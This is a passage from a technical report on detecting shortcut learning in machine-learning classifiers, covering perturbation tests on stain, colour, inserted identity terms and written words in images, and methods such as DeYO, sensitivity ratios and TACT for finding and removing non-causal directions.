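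On the skin photographs, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) were among the words that most increased the probability of "malignant". Most of the photographs that best matched these words showed blue or purple ink. Dermatologists often use ink to mark a lesion for biopsy, so it is a sign that a doctor already found the lesion suspicious. For lighter skin, the words lost their importance when the prompt contained worked examples.

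Janizek and colleagues then tested the effect of the ink directly by adding coloured dots to generated images of plain skin. On darker skin, the dots made the model more likely to answer "malignant" whether or not the prompt included worked examples. On lighter skin, they did so only without the examples. A model's dependence on a shortcut can therefore change with the prompt even though its weights stay the same, so an audit that uses one prompt may miss a shortcut that appears with another.

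A second OpenFlamingo model was also influenced by the body part in the background, giving lower probabilities of malignancy to generated images of faces, necks and scalps than to images of plain skin. Janizek and colleagues warn that this could lead to missed cancers. However, body part is a less clear-cut shortcut than ink. If some kinds of lesion really are more often benign on the face, body part resembles habitat in the camera-trap photographs and could be useful evidence wherever that pattern holds.

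They found another likely shortcut in a model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the most influential words was "wiring", which matched X-rays showing pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Like the ink, these show that doctors already considered the patient ill. The evidence comes from the word's ranking and from inspecting the best-matching images. They did not test the effect by adding or removing the wires and leads, which is how they confirmed the effect of the ink.

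## Perturbation tests with colour, stain and inserted text

A perturbation test changes one thing at a time, unlike a comparison between hospitals. The tester keeps a trained model fixed, copies each input, changes only a factor that should be non-causal in the copy, and compares the model's outputs for the two versions. The tissue, object or sentence is otherwise the same, so the edit must have caused any consistent difference in output.

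### Flip rates and controls

The simplest measure is the flip rate. For *n* inputs *x* with edited copies *x*′,

flip rate = (number of inputs for which the predicted class of *x*′ differs from that of *x*) / *n*.

Another measure picks up changes that are too small to alter the class. If *s<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the model's score for class *k*, the mean change in class score is

(1/*n*) Σ [*s<sub>k</sub>*(*x*′) − *s<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)].

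The sign of the average change shows whether the edit pushes the model towards the class or away from it. Increases and decreases cancel out in this average, so it helps to report the average size of the changes as well.

Neither measure needs correct labels, so a hospital can run the test on its own unlabelled slides. Accuracy may not show the effect of an edit. If the edit turns 5 per cent of predictions from right to wrong and another 5 per cent from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same while the flip rate is 10 per cent.

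A high flip rate alone does not show that a classifier relies on the tested factor, because some classifiers change many of their answers after almost any edit. A control edit can reveal such classifiers. Suppose a tester alters the stain of 1,000 patches, then adds faint random speckle to fresh copies of the originals, changing the average pixel by as much as the stain edit did. The table gives invented results for two classifiers.

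| Patches whose predicted class changed | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| **After the stain edit** | 80 | 80 |
| **After the speckle** | 70 | 10 |
| **After the stain edit only** | 30 | 75 |
| **After the speckle only** | 20 | 5 |

The stain edit flips 8 per cent of each classifier's predictions. Speckle flips almost as many of A's predictions, and the difference of 10 patches has a standard error of √(30 + 20), or about 7, so it could easily be chance. For B, the difference is 70 patches with a standard error of about 9, so only B shows clear evidence of responding to the stain in particular.

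### Changing the stain

Haematoxylin binds to DNA and RNA and colours the cell nuclei purplish blue, while eosin binds to proteins and colours the surrounding material pink. Stain jitter, described earlier, can change one dye without the other because the light that the dyes absorb, measured on a logarithmic scale as optical density, adds up:

optical density ≈ *i*<sub>H</sub>*s*<sub>H</sub> + *i*<sub>E</sub>*s*<sub>E</sub> + *i*<sub>R</sub>*s*<sub>R</sub>.

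Each *s* is a list of three numbers giving the colour of haematoxylin, eosin or a residual, and each *i* is an amount. A pixel's red, green and blue values give three equations for the three unknown amounts.

In *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology* (2018), Tellez, Balkenhol and colleagues used this calculation to create stain jitter. *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019) compared a light version, which draws random values between −0.05 and 0.05, with a strong one, which draws them between −0.2 and 0.2. If a pixel contains only haematoxylin and lets through 40 per cent of the light, a 5 per cent increase in the dye lowers this to 38 per cent, and a 20 per cent increase lowers it to 33 per cent.

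Many versions use the same dye colours for every slide. *Stain Consistency Learning* (2023) warns that this can separate a slide's stains poorly if its dyes look very different from the assumed ones. Some of the nuclear colour may then be assigned to eosin, so jittering the eosin would also alter the nuclei. The alternative is to estimate each slide's dye colours by finding the plane in which most of its optical densities lie and locating the two dyes within it.

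Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, estimated the colours this way but used values from real slides instead of random jitter. They measured the dyes in the matched PLISM slides and chose four reference conditions: weak staining, strong staining, dyes with similar colours and dyes with distinct colours. They then recoloured new slides from 738 patients with colorectal cancer to match each condition.

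The 306 classifiers in the test predict microsatellite instability, a tumour marker of faulty DNA repair. Schoenpflug and colleagues trained 300 of them, 100 on each of three foundation models, and the other six were already public. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random tumour with the marker higher than a random tumour without it. The table gives changes in hundredths of AUC.

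| Simulated condition | Median change | Largest fall | Classifiers that did best here |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak staining** | −0.50 | 4.50 | 30 |
| **Strong staining** | +0.12 | 4.36 | 127 |
| **Distinct dye colours** | −0.07 | 3.17 | 51 |
| **Similar dye colours** | −0.57 | 7.78 | 33 |

The remaining 65 classifiers did best on the unaltered slides. AUC on those slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911, and the gap between a classifier's best and worst conditions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. More accurate classifiers were only slightly more stable. The paper gives the correlation between AUC and this gap as −0.22 in its abstract and −0.28 in its results.

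Classifiers that used Virchow2 were less stable than those that used UNI2-h or H-Optimus-1, although Virchow2 had done well in the comparisons of hospital signatures. One of the three best classifiers used CTransPath, a foundation model that had done poorly in those comparisons. A hospital's signature includes more than its stain, and the network that combines the patches can reduce or increase the stain's effect. Ranking the representations therefore can't replace testing the finished classifier.

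The edits were realistic in strength, since the patients' own slides covered almost the whole range between the reference conditions. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if a stain raised every score by 0.1. A classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would still reclassify every tumour that had scored between 0.4 and 0.5. The largest falls in AUC are also hard to interpret, because nuclei stand out less from their surroundings when the two dyes have similar colours, and a pathologist might find those slides harder to read too.

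The simulation removes almost all of the residual, the part of the colour that neither dye explains, while the original slides keep it. Splitting each slide and recombining it with its own dye values would be a useful further control, because it would show how much of the change comes from losing the residual alone.

### When colour is a fair target

Colour edits are a fair test when the equipment produces the colour, as a laboratory's dyes do for slides and a microphone's gain does for the spectrograms in BirdCalls. The tester can then limit the edits to changes that the physical process could produce. For gain, that means shifting all the colours together, because recolouring separate parts of the spectrogram would alter the call. A very large reduction in loudness could also hide a faint call.

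In photographs, colour may help define the class, as with the strawberries mentioned earlier. The scarlet ibis and the American white ibis have nearly the same shape, so a classifier that changes its answer when someone recolours a scarlet ibis white is doing what a birdwatcher would do. A slight shift towards yellow is still a fair test on the same photograph, because evening light also makes real birds look yellower.

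The range of an edit can therefore matter as much as its kind. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (Yuan, Pinto et al., 2024) gives a similar example with rotation, which usually leaves an object's class unchanged but can turn a handwritten 6 into a 9 if the angle exceeds 90 degrees. It also makes sense to report flip rates by class, because a high flip rate under hue changes suggests a shortcut for "car" but not for "strawberry".

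### Swapping identity terms

In text, a tester can replace one word in a sentence and leave the rest intact. Researchers have tested toxicity classifiers since at least 2018 by swapping the names of social groups. HateCheck, a 2021 test suite, does this with fixed sentence templates. Classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, misjudged its examples of abuse against women about twice as often as its examples of abuse against other groups.

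Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, repeated the test on four recent large language models. They filled each of 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95 per cent.

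Changing only the group altered the verdict in 10.5 per cent of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2 per cent for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9 per cent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. These figures include every template whose seven versions did not all receive the same verdict. If exactly one version differs in each of these templates, 6 of the 21 possible pairs disagree, so a single random swap would change Hy4 Preview's verdict about 3 per cent of the time.

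Most of the differences concerned women. Wang and Song compared each group's error rate with the average for the other six groups on the same templates. Hy4 failed to flag hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. The models also had to explain their verdicts. Hy4 failed to flag the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, its explanation described the statement as personal or not aimed at the group, but described the same words about another group as an attack on a protected group. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but they show that it gave different criteria for identical wording.

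The paired design also removed most of an apparent bias in the opposite direction. GLM flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6 per cent for any other group, but the excess shrank to 3.6 points on identical templates. The unpaired gap came largely from differences between the sentences used for each group. Eight of the 13 false alarms involved slurs that members of a group use about themselves, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

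Swapping one group for another in a comment only compares groups with each other, so a classifier that treated every mention of any group as toxic would have a flip rate of zero. To detect this, the tester has to add a mention to a comment that has none. Liu and colleagues insert sentences that do this, but they use them to find non-causal directions inside a network.

### Written words in photographs

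Words in an image can also mislead models that relate images to text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a caption fits an image. When Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects that year, CLIP named what was written on the label instead of the object, as *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) built a larger test from 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". To control for the presence of the note itself, they made a second version of each photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note. They made a third version by adding the word again in a printed typeface. The model had to choose between the object and the written word.

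| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI)** | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| **SigLIP ViT-B-16** | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| **LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters** | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| **LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters** | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. Accuracy fell by 65 points for the CLIP model in the table, so adding the word changed at least 65 per cent of its answers. Accuracy also fell as the notes took up more of the picture.

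Both LLaVA models receive images through that same CLIP network, but the larger one was much less affected, so a system can evidently correct for a shortcut in one of its parts.

The multimodal models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not describe current systems. But CLIP networks are still common components, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant text still biases them towards the meaning of the words. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports a baseline accuracy of 48.3 per cent on ImageNet photographs with the name of a wrong class in the middle. That figure is harder to interpret because a sticker there can also cover the object.

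### Destroying the shape

A tester can also reverse the procedure by removing a causal feature and checking whether the prediction survives. DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object", does this by cutting an image into square patches and shuffling them. The object loses its shape, but colours and fine textures remain. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which introduced the method, measures the effect as

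*p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x*′),

where *ŷ* is the class that the model predicts for the intact image *x*, and *x*′ is the shuffled copy. If the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 before shuffling and 0.30 afterwards, the difference is 0.65 and the shape probably mattered. If the probability only falls to 0.90, the model may have been relying on the colour of the water.

DeYO uses this score to choose examples for test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps learning from unlabelled test data. The usual approach makes the model more certain of its predictions, and often favours those that are already confident. This is risky on Waterbirds, where the most confident quarter of predictions in the lowest-accuracy group was the least accurate. DeYO therefore learns only from images with both a confident prediction and a large fall in probability after shuffling.

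| Worst-group accuracy | Before adaptation | Tent, which does not select examples | DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 64.9% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| **Coloured digits** | 20.1% | 9.8% | 67.4% |

These gains suggest that the score often separates predictions based on shape from those based on a shortcut. The evidence is indirect, because DeYO also reweights the examples it selects. Shuffling breaks up a shoreline as well as a bird, so a large fall in probability could come from reliance on the background. On tissue slides, a small fall might not indicate a shortcut, since a single patch may contain enough cells for a correct diagnosis.

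### Sensitivity ratios

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right edit. Natural variation between sources can suggest what to look for. In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) compared images from one lake camera on ten separate days with the training images. They divided the fall in accuracy by how far a measured image property had shifted, then designed augmentations for the properties with the highest ratios. But several properties can shift on the same day, and this calculation cannot identify which of them caused the errors.

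*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) combines edits with data from several environments (domains in this report). The method works on tabular data, with one environment as the reference. For each of the others, it replaces one feature in every example with a random value of that feature from the reference environment, and records the average size of the change in the model's output. The normalised sensitivity ratio is the variance of these averages across environments divided by the square of their mean.

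Suppose a linear model uses measurements of cell shape and stain from three hospitals, one of which is the reference. Both measurements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 at every hospital. Mean cell shape is the same everywhere, but mean stain differs from the reference by 1 unit at the second hospital and 3 units at the third. Replacing the cell shape measurement changes it by an average of 1.13 units at both of these hospitals, so its ratio is zero. Replacing the stain measurement changes it by an average of 1.40 units at the second hospital and 3.02 at the third, so its ratio is 0.13.

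The model multiplies each change by its weight for that feature, and this weight cancels out of the ratio. A stain feature with a tiny weight therefore scores the same 0.13 as one that dominates the prediction. Vlontzos and colleagues consider this an advantage because it exposes non-causal features that a model uses only slightly. However, the ratio does not measure how strongly the model relies on a feature. In the linear case, one could calculate the ratio from the data alone.

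They prove that, in their linear setting, the ratio is zero for causal features and positive for non-causal ones. They also state when it fails:

- If causal features are distributed differently in different environments, as when hospitals treat different mixes of patients, the ratio can label them non-causal.
- With only two environments, or when all the others are equally far from the reference, the ratio is zero for every feature. Shifts of +1 and −1 count as equally far.
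- When the shifts are small, the signal falls with the fourth power of their size, so halving them leaves about a sixteenth of it.
- A feature that mixes causal and non-causal information also gives a weaker signal. An equal mixture leaves about a sixteenth.

The first condition rules out much of the hospital data in the previous section. In simulations that met all the conditions, with at least five environments and large enough shifts, the method separated the two kinds of feature perfectly. Real data gave much weaker results. For a bicycle-hire dataset with eight causal features out of twelve, an average of 75 per cent of the seven top-ranked features were causal, compared with 67 per cent for a random ranking. Temperature was one of the causal features, and its mean differed by 6 to 9 degrees Celsius between environments, which breaks the first condition. On wine data, the best result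 was 57 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for a random ranking.

### Unrealistic edits and changed labels

If an edit changes a model's output consistently, and by more than a suitable control does, then the model is sensitive to something the edit altered, at least on inputs like those tested. This sensitivity alone does not predict accuracy at a new hospital, which also depends on how common and how large such differences are there. Unchanged predictions are weaker evidence, for the reasons given in the section on theory.

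A test can mislead if it creates inputs unlike any the model will receive in use, because the model may respond to their strangeness instead of the factor under test. Comparing the test inputs with real variation can reveal this. In the experiment with sticky notes, handwritten and printed words had the same effect on about 85 per cent of images, averaged over most of the CLIP-type models. When the effects differed, it was usually the printed word that misled the model, so digital edits were a good substitute for handwriting but somewhat overstated the problem. Realism matters in text too, because swapping group names can produce sentences that nobody would write. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) includes a substitution technique based on sentence log-likelihood, a measure of how probable a sentence is.

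An edit can also change the correct label or make it debatable. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) describes a language model that inserted "stock market" and "National Exchange" into a news story to turn it from sport into business. The story was still about a baseball game and a well-known pitcher, so a reader could reasonably call it sport. A direct way to find such cases is to ask people to label a sample of the edited copies without showing them the originals.

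Identity swaps have a subtler form of this problem. Under HateCheck's definition, hostility is hate speech only if it targets a protected group, so the name of the group helps determine the label. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. When Wang and Song added it to the prompt, Hy4's excess of missed statements about immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. A literal reading of the definition supports those answers, but the definition does list sex, and Hy4's excess of missed statements about women was still 6.7 points.

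## Finding non-causal directions inside a network

Editing an input moves its representation in the network and can also change the predicted class. If the edit altered only the stain, the direction in which the representation moves should show how the network encodes the stain. One could then remove that direction from the representation and classify what remains, without retraining the network. Liu and colleagues based Test-time Adaptation by Causal Trimming (TACT) on this idea. Like DeYO, TACT adapts a trained model using unlabelled test data, but it changes predictions directly instead of choosing which ones the model should learn from.

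### How trimming works

Given a tissue patch from a new hospital, TACT makes *n* copies with randomly jittered stain, and the network computes a representation of the original and each copy. All *n* + 1 images show the same cells, so the differences between their representations should come from the stain.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these representations differ most. It subtracts their mean *z̄* from each one and computes the matrix

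*C* = Σ (*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z̄*)(*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z̄*)<sup>T</sup>,

where the sum runs over the original and all the copies. The eigenvectors of *C* are perpendicular directions of length 1. The representations vary most along *e*<sub>1</sub>. Among the directions perpendicular to *e*<sub>1</sub>, they vary most along *e*<sub>2</sub>, and so on.

TACT removes the first *m* of these directions from the original representation *z* and from the vector *q<sub>k</sub>* of each class *k*:

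*ẑ* = *z* − Σ (*z* · *e<sub>i</sub>*)*e<sub>i</sub>*

*q̂<sub>k</sub>* = *q<sub>k</sub>* − Σ (*q<sub>k</sub>* · *e<sub>i</sub>*)*e<sub>i</sub>*

with both sums running from 1 to *m*. The number *z* · *e<sub>i</sub>* is how far *z* extends along *e<sub>i</sub>*, so nothing of *z* remains in that direction after the subtraction. Liu and colleagues call the class vectors prototypes, because each serves as a template for its class.

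Directions estimated from a single patch are noisy. TACT therefore averages the trimmed class vectors over all the inputs in a batch, and keeps a running average *q̄<sub>k</sub>* over batches. After batch *b*,

*q̄<sub>k</sub>* = ((*b* − 1)/*b*) × (previous *q̄<sub>k</sub>*) + (1/*b*) × (average *q̂<sub>k</sub>* in batch *b*).

The predicted class is the one with the highest score *ẑ* · *q̄<sub>k</sub>*.

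Trimming the class vectors matters only because of this averaging. If TACT trimmed *ẑ* and *q̂<sub>k</sub>* using the directions from one input, *ẑ* · *q̂<sub>k</sub>* would equal *ẑ* · *q<sub>k</sub>*, because *ẑ* has no component along the directions removed from it.

### Trimming the two-feature classifier

In a small example based on the rule *c* + 4*s* from the section on theory, the representation consists of two numbers, the causal feature *c* and the non-causal feature *s*. The decision weights Δ*q*, the difference between the two class vectors, are (1, 4). A test input with true class +1 has the representation (0.8, −0.9), so *c* points to the right class and *s* to the wrong one. The score is 0.8 − 4 × 0.9 = −2.8, so the prediction is wrong.

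If the augmentation changes only *s*, the direction of greatest variance is (0, 1). Trimming leaves (0.8, 0) and a score of +0.8, which is right.

Trimming every input this way produces a classifier that uses only *c*. It does much better than *c* + 4*s* when the link between *s* and the label reverses, but worse on data like the training data. For instance, an input with true class +1 and representation (−0.2, 0.9) is classified correctly before trimming, with a score of +3.4, but incorrectly afterward, with a score of −0.2.

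Now suppose that the augmentation also changes the causal feature, raising *c* by 3 units whenever it raises *s* by 4. The direction is then (0.6, 0.8). The representation (0.8, −0.9) has a component of −0.24 along this direction. Trimming that component leaves (0.944, −0.708), and the score is −1.89, which is still wrong.

Using this direction for every input would change the decision weights from (1, 4) to (−1.28, 0.96), so causal evidence for a class would count against that class. Accuracy would be lower than without trimming, at 41 per cent on data like the training data and 5 per cent when the link reverses. A real representation has hundreds of dimensions, so removing one leaves far more causal information than it does here, but the same kind of damage can occur.

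The direction tilts like this only if the augmentation moves the two features together. If it moved them independently, principal component analysis would find the direction of whichever feature varied more. That would still be (0, 1) if *s* varied more, but it would be (1, 0) if *c* did, and trimming would then remove the causal feature.

Averaging the class vectors can correct the prediction for an input whose own direction is bad. Suppose TACT finds the direction (0, 1) for 90 per cent of inputs and (0.6, 0.8) for the rest. The averaged decision weights are then about (0.77, 0.10), and the misclassified input now scores +0.66, even though TACT still trims its representation along (0.6, 0.8).

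### Three propositions

Liu and colleagues prove three propositions about when trimming gives the right answer, for two classes and without the averaging. They split the score into the part from the removed directions and the part from the rest. For the input (0.8, −0.9) and the removed direction (0, 1), these parts are −3.6 and +0.8.

By Proposition 1, trimming corrects a wrong prediction if the remaining part favours the right class and the removed part favours the wrong class by a larger amount. When the classifier gets an input wrong, the first condition implies the second.

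Proposition 2 gives conditions under which enough causal information remains after trimming. It assumes an ideal classifier that uses the same representation, ignores non-causal features and is always right. This classifier is still right after trimming if the removed directions contributed nothing to its score, counted against the right class, or supplied only part of the score in favour of that class.

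Proposition 3 covers predictions that were correct before the removal. They stay correct if the removed part contributed nothing or counted against the correct class. If it supported the correct class, they stay correct as long as the trimmed representation satisfies Proposition 2 and the real classifier agrees with the ideal one on what remains.

Nobody could check these conditions at a new hospital, because doing so would require the correct labels and, for Proposition 2, the ideal classifier. The propositions also give no estimate of how often real inputs meet the conditions, so the case for TACT depends on experiments.

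### Results on five datasets

Liu and colleagues tested TACT on three datasets, using colour jitter as the augmentation for BirdCalls, stain jitter for Camelyon17, and inserted sentences that mention identities for CivilComments. They also tested networks trained on ImageNet on two other datasets. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects, such as paintings and cartoons, and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 photographs collected years after ImageNet by the same method. Nobody knows exactly what shifts in these two datasets, so the researchers used AutoAugment and RandomAugment, which apply a general-purpose mixture of image changes. The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, for CivilComments and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, for everything else.

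The table compares TACT with three other ways of adapting to unlabelled test data. T3A recomputes the class vectors from confident test examples. SHOT retrains the feature extractor using the model's own confident predictions. TAST trains a small module on top of the feature extractor using each example's nearest neighbours. TACT-adapt is a variant of TACT that retrains the network with TACT's predictions as labels. The figures are macro F1 for BirdCalls, worst-group accuracy for CivilComments and accuracy for the other datasets.

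| | BirdCalls | Camelyon17 | CivilComments | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No adaptation** | 22.7% | 62.3% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 63.0% |
| **T3A** | 26.2% | 70.0% | 56.4% | 41.8% | 62.9% |
| **TACT** | 31.1% | 70.2% | 71.8% | 43.6% | 63.3% |
| **SHOT** | 26.8% | 80.3% | 13.9% | 48.8% | 63.3% |
| **TAST** | 26.1% | 83.0% | 56.6% | 41.1% | 62.8% |
| **TACT-adapt** | 31.3% | 83.7% | 72.0% | 48.8% | 63.4% |

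The gain on CivilComments is by far the largest. No method without trimming raised worst-group accuracy there by more than 1.2 points, and SHOT lowered it sharply. But those methods had no information about the shortcut, whereas the sentences inserted for TACT encode the fact that it involves identities. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of both that information and trimming.

The gain also depends on the network. With BERT, a larger language model, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was already 67.6 per cent, and TACT raised it to only 69.8. On Camelyon17, TACT raised the accuracy of a transformer that divides images into smaller patches from 65.4 to 72.9 per cent, about the same improvement as before.

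Several of the leads in the table are too small to mean much. On Camelyon17, TACT was 0.2 points ahead of T3A, whose results had a standard deviation of 2.0 points over three runs. TACT-adapt was 0.7 points ahead of TAST there, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.4. TACT-adapt was ahead of SHOT by only 0.02 points on ImageNet-R and 0.12 points on ImageNet-V2. Most of the difference between TACT and TACT-adapt on Camelyon17 probably comes from retraining, since SHOT reached 80.3 per cent without trimming.

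An ablation, in which the researchers left out parts of the method, separates the effects of trimming the representation and averaging the class vectors.

| | BirdCalls | Camelyon17 | CivilComments | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No adaptation** | 22.7% | 62.3% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 63.0% |
| **Trimmed representation only** | 25.9% | 69.4% | 67.8% | 43.2% | 63.2% |
| **Averaged trimmed class vectors only** | 27.4% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 42.2% | 63.0% |
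| **Both** | 31.1% | 70.2% | 71.8% | 43.6% | 63.3% |

Trimming the representation by itself produced 7.1 of the 7.9 points gained on Camelyon17 and 12.5 of the 16.4 gained on CivilComments. On BirdCalls, the averaged class vectors helped more than trimming did. Using these vectors with untrimmed representations amounts to giving the network a new linear head, as last-layer retraining does, but without labels.

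Liu and colleagues also applied TACT to networks trained with the same augmentations. On Camelyon17, such a network was 74.1 per cent accurate before trimming, so augmenting the training data improved accuracy more than trimming an ordinary network did. Trimming then raised its accuracy to 77.3 per cent. This fits the calculation in which weak jitter reduced a classifier's dependence on *s* without eliminating it. On CivilComments, trimming raised the augmented network's worst-group accuracy from 64.6 to 68.8 per cent, still below the 71.8 per cent that TACT reached with the ordinary network.

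The method is slow because the network has to process every copy. Classifying the 724 test clips in BirdCalls took 112 seconds with 128 copies of each clip and 324 seconds with 512, compared with under 8 seconds for T3A. But the method doesn't need large batches. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was 43.5 per cent when the images arrived one at a time and 43.6 per cent in batches of 64.

### Are the removed directions non-causal?

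Higher accuracy does not prove that the removed directions were non-causal, and one result on Camelyon17 suggests that the direction of greatest variance may be causal. When Liu and colleagues replaced stain jitter with RandomAugment, accuracy rose from 70.2 to 79.7 per cent only if they kept the first principal component and removed directions from the second onwards. Removing the first component, which they suspect contains important causal features, made the classifier worse.

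If they are right, the largest movement in the representation was causal, which contradicts the assumption behind the method. This could happen because general-purpose augmentations can change the apparent shape and sharpness of cells as well as their colour, and a network that has learned to recognise tumours may respond strongly to such changes. It is also odd that a general-purpose augmentation beat one designed to imitate differences in staining. Perhaps the hospitals also differ in ways that stain jitter doesn't imitate, such as their scanners.

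Colour jitter was the wrong choice for ordinary photographs, lowering accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 63.0 to 61.9 per cent. It made no difference to accuracy on ImageNet-R.

The researchers used the correct labels to decide which components to keep. For every method in the comparison, they chose the settings that did best on the test data itself. But they could choose from 128 combinations of *n* and *m* for TACT, compared with nine settings for LAME and two for FOA, two of its competitors, and a larger search is more likely to find a setting that does well by chance. Chance can hardly explain a gain of 16 points on a test set of 133,782 comments, though it might explain part of the gain on BirdCalls.

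A hospital that wanted to use TACT would have to choose the augmentation and the number of directions some other way. Liu and colleagues recommend trying augmentations on a small labelled sample of the new data. The hospital could also use that sample to retrain the network's last linear layer, which would be a natural comparison for TACT. Another useful control would be to remove random directions, or the directions in which unedited slides differ most. If these gave similar gains, the augmentation would explain little of TACT's improvement.

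Trimming also assumes that the network encodes causal information in directions perpendicular to the removed ones. Ordinary training does not ensure this, and if the directions are not perpendicular, trimming removes some of the causal information too. For example, if the directions for cell shape and stain were 60 degrees apart, removing the stain direction would shorten the cell-shape vector by 13 per cent, or by half if they were 30 degrees apart.

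Liu and colleagues tried independent component analysis, which doesn't require perpendicular directions. It raised macro F1 on BirdCalls to only 25.5 per cent, compared with 31.1 for principal component analysis. This doesn't settle whether the perpendicular directions were right, because independent component analysis assumes that the components are statistically independent and not normally distributed, and the effects of colour jitter may meet neither condition.

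Heat maps offer some support for the intended interpretation. On ImageNet-R pictures, they suggest that trimmed predictions depended more on the animals and less on the branches around a snowbird and the water around a shark. But these are a few selected examples, and a heat map of a picture cannot show which directions in the representation carry the causal information.

### Directions that the head ignores

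Removing a non-causal direction *e* does not change a two-class prediction if the linear head gives *e* no weight (Δ*q* · *e* = 0). Principal component analysis ranks directions by how far the augmentation moves the representation along them, regardless of the head's weights.

Suppose we add a third feature, the slide's overall brightness, to the two-feature representation, and the decision weights are (1, 4, 0). If stain jitter changes brightness with a standard deviation of 10 and *s* with a standard deviation of 1, the first principal component is (0, 0, 1). Removing it leaves the score of the misclassified input at −2.8. TACT would have to remove two directions to eliminate *s*.

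One could avoid this by multiplying the variance along each direction by (Δ*q* · *e*)². The product is the variance that direction contributes to the score. In the example, brightness contributes 100 × 0 = 0 and *s* contributes 1 × 16 = 16, so *s* ranks first.

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the general form of this problem. Write the classifier as *k*(*h*(*x*)), where *h* computes the representation of the input *x* and *k* is the head. Many pairs of *h* and *k* give exactly the same predictions, and the set of these pairs is called a fiber. The predictions determine a property of the representation if and only if that property is the same for every permitted pair in the fiber.

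Most properties of interest fail this test, because one can always add information that the head ignores. Take any extra fact *a*(*x*) about the input, such as which hospital it came from, and define

*h*′(*x*) = (*h*(*x*), *a*(*x*)) and *k*′(*u*, *v*) = *k*(*u*).

The new network gives the same predictions as the old one for every input, but its representation now encodes the hospital. Sevetlidis did this with a classifier for OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in several visual styles. Adding the style to the representation raised a simple classifier's accuracy at recognising the style from 66.7 to 100 per cent, without changing any of the network's predictions. The construction guarantees this result, so the experiment shows that it is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

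With the extra restriction that the head never gives two different representations the same output, any edit that leaves the output unchanged must also leave the representation unchanged. But an ordinary two-class head reduces hundreds of numbers to a single score, so very different representations can get the same score.

Sevetlidis also trained networks on Waterbirds with five methods, ten times each, and chose versions with similar average accuracy. The table shows the standard method and three alternatives. Background accuracy is the accuracy of a linear classifier at recognising the background from the representation.

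| Training | Background accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 88.7% | 59.0% |
| **Narrow representation** | 82.1% | 55.2% |
| **Penalty on information in the representation** | 85.5% | 54.5% |
| **Penalty on changes under augmentation** | 89.3% | 63.1% |

The methods that made the background harder to recognise did not improve worst-group accuracy. The standard deviations were 8 to 12 points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Still, there is no sign that storing less about the background made these networks depend on it less.

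### Directions from repeated recordings

Long before TACT, researchers used a similar subtraction to recognise speakers by voice. A telephone handset or line changes how a person sounds, much as a laboratory's stain changes how tissue looks. *Channel compensation for SVM speaker recognition* (Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell, 2004) introduced nuisance attribute projection to remove the effects of the handset and line.

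The procedure finds the unwanted directions from real recordings instead of artificial edits. Vesnicer and Mihelič (2008), in *The Likelihood Ratio Decision Criterion for Nuisance Attribute Projection*, used 4,551 recordings of 305 people, with at least eight sessions per person. They described the sound of each recording with about 13,000 numbers and subtracted each person's average from that person's recordings, which left only the variation within a single voice. They used principal component analysis to find the 40 directions in which this variation was greatest, and projected them out.

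The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the right speaker. It fell from 7.5 to 6.1 per cent for a support vector machine, and from 9.9 to 6.4 per cent for a classifier based on likelihood ratios, which needed a modified version of the procedure.

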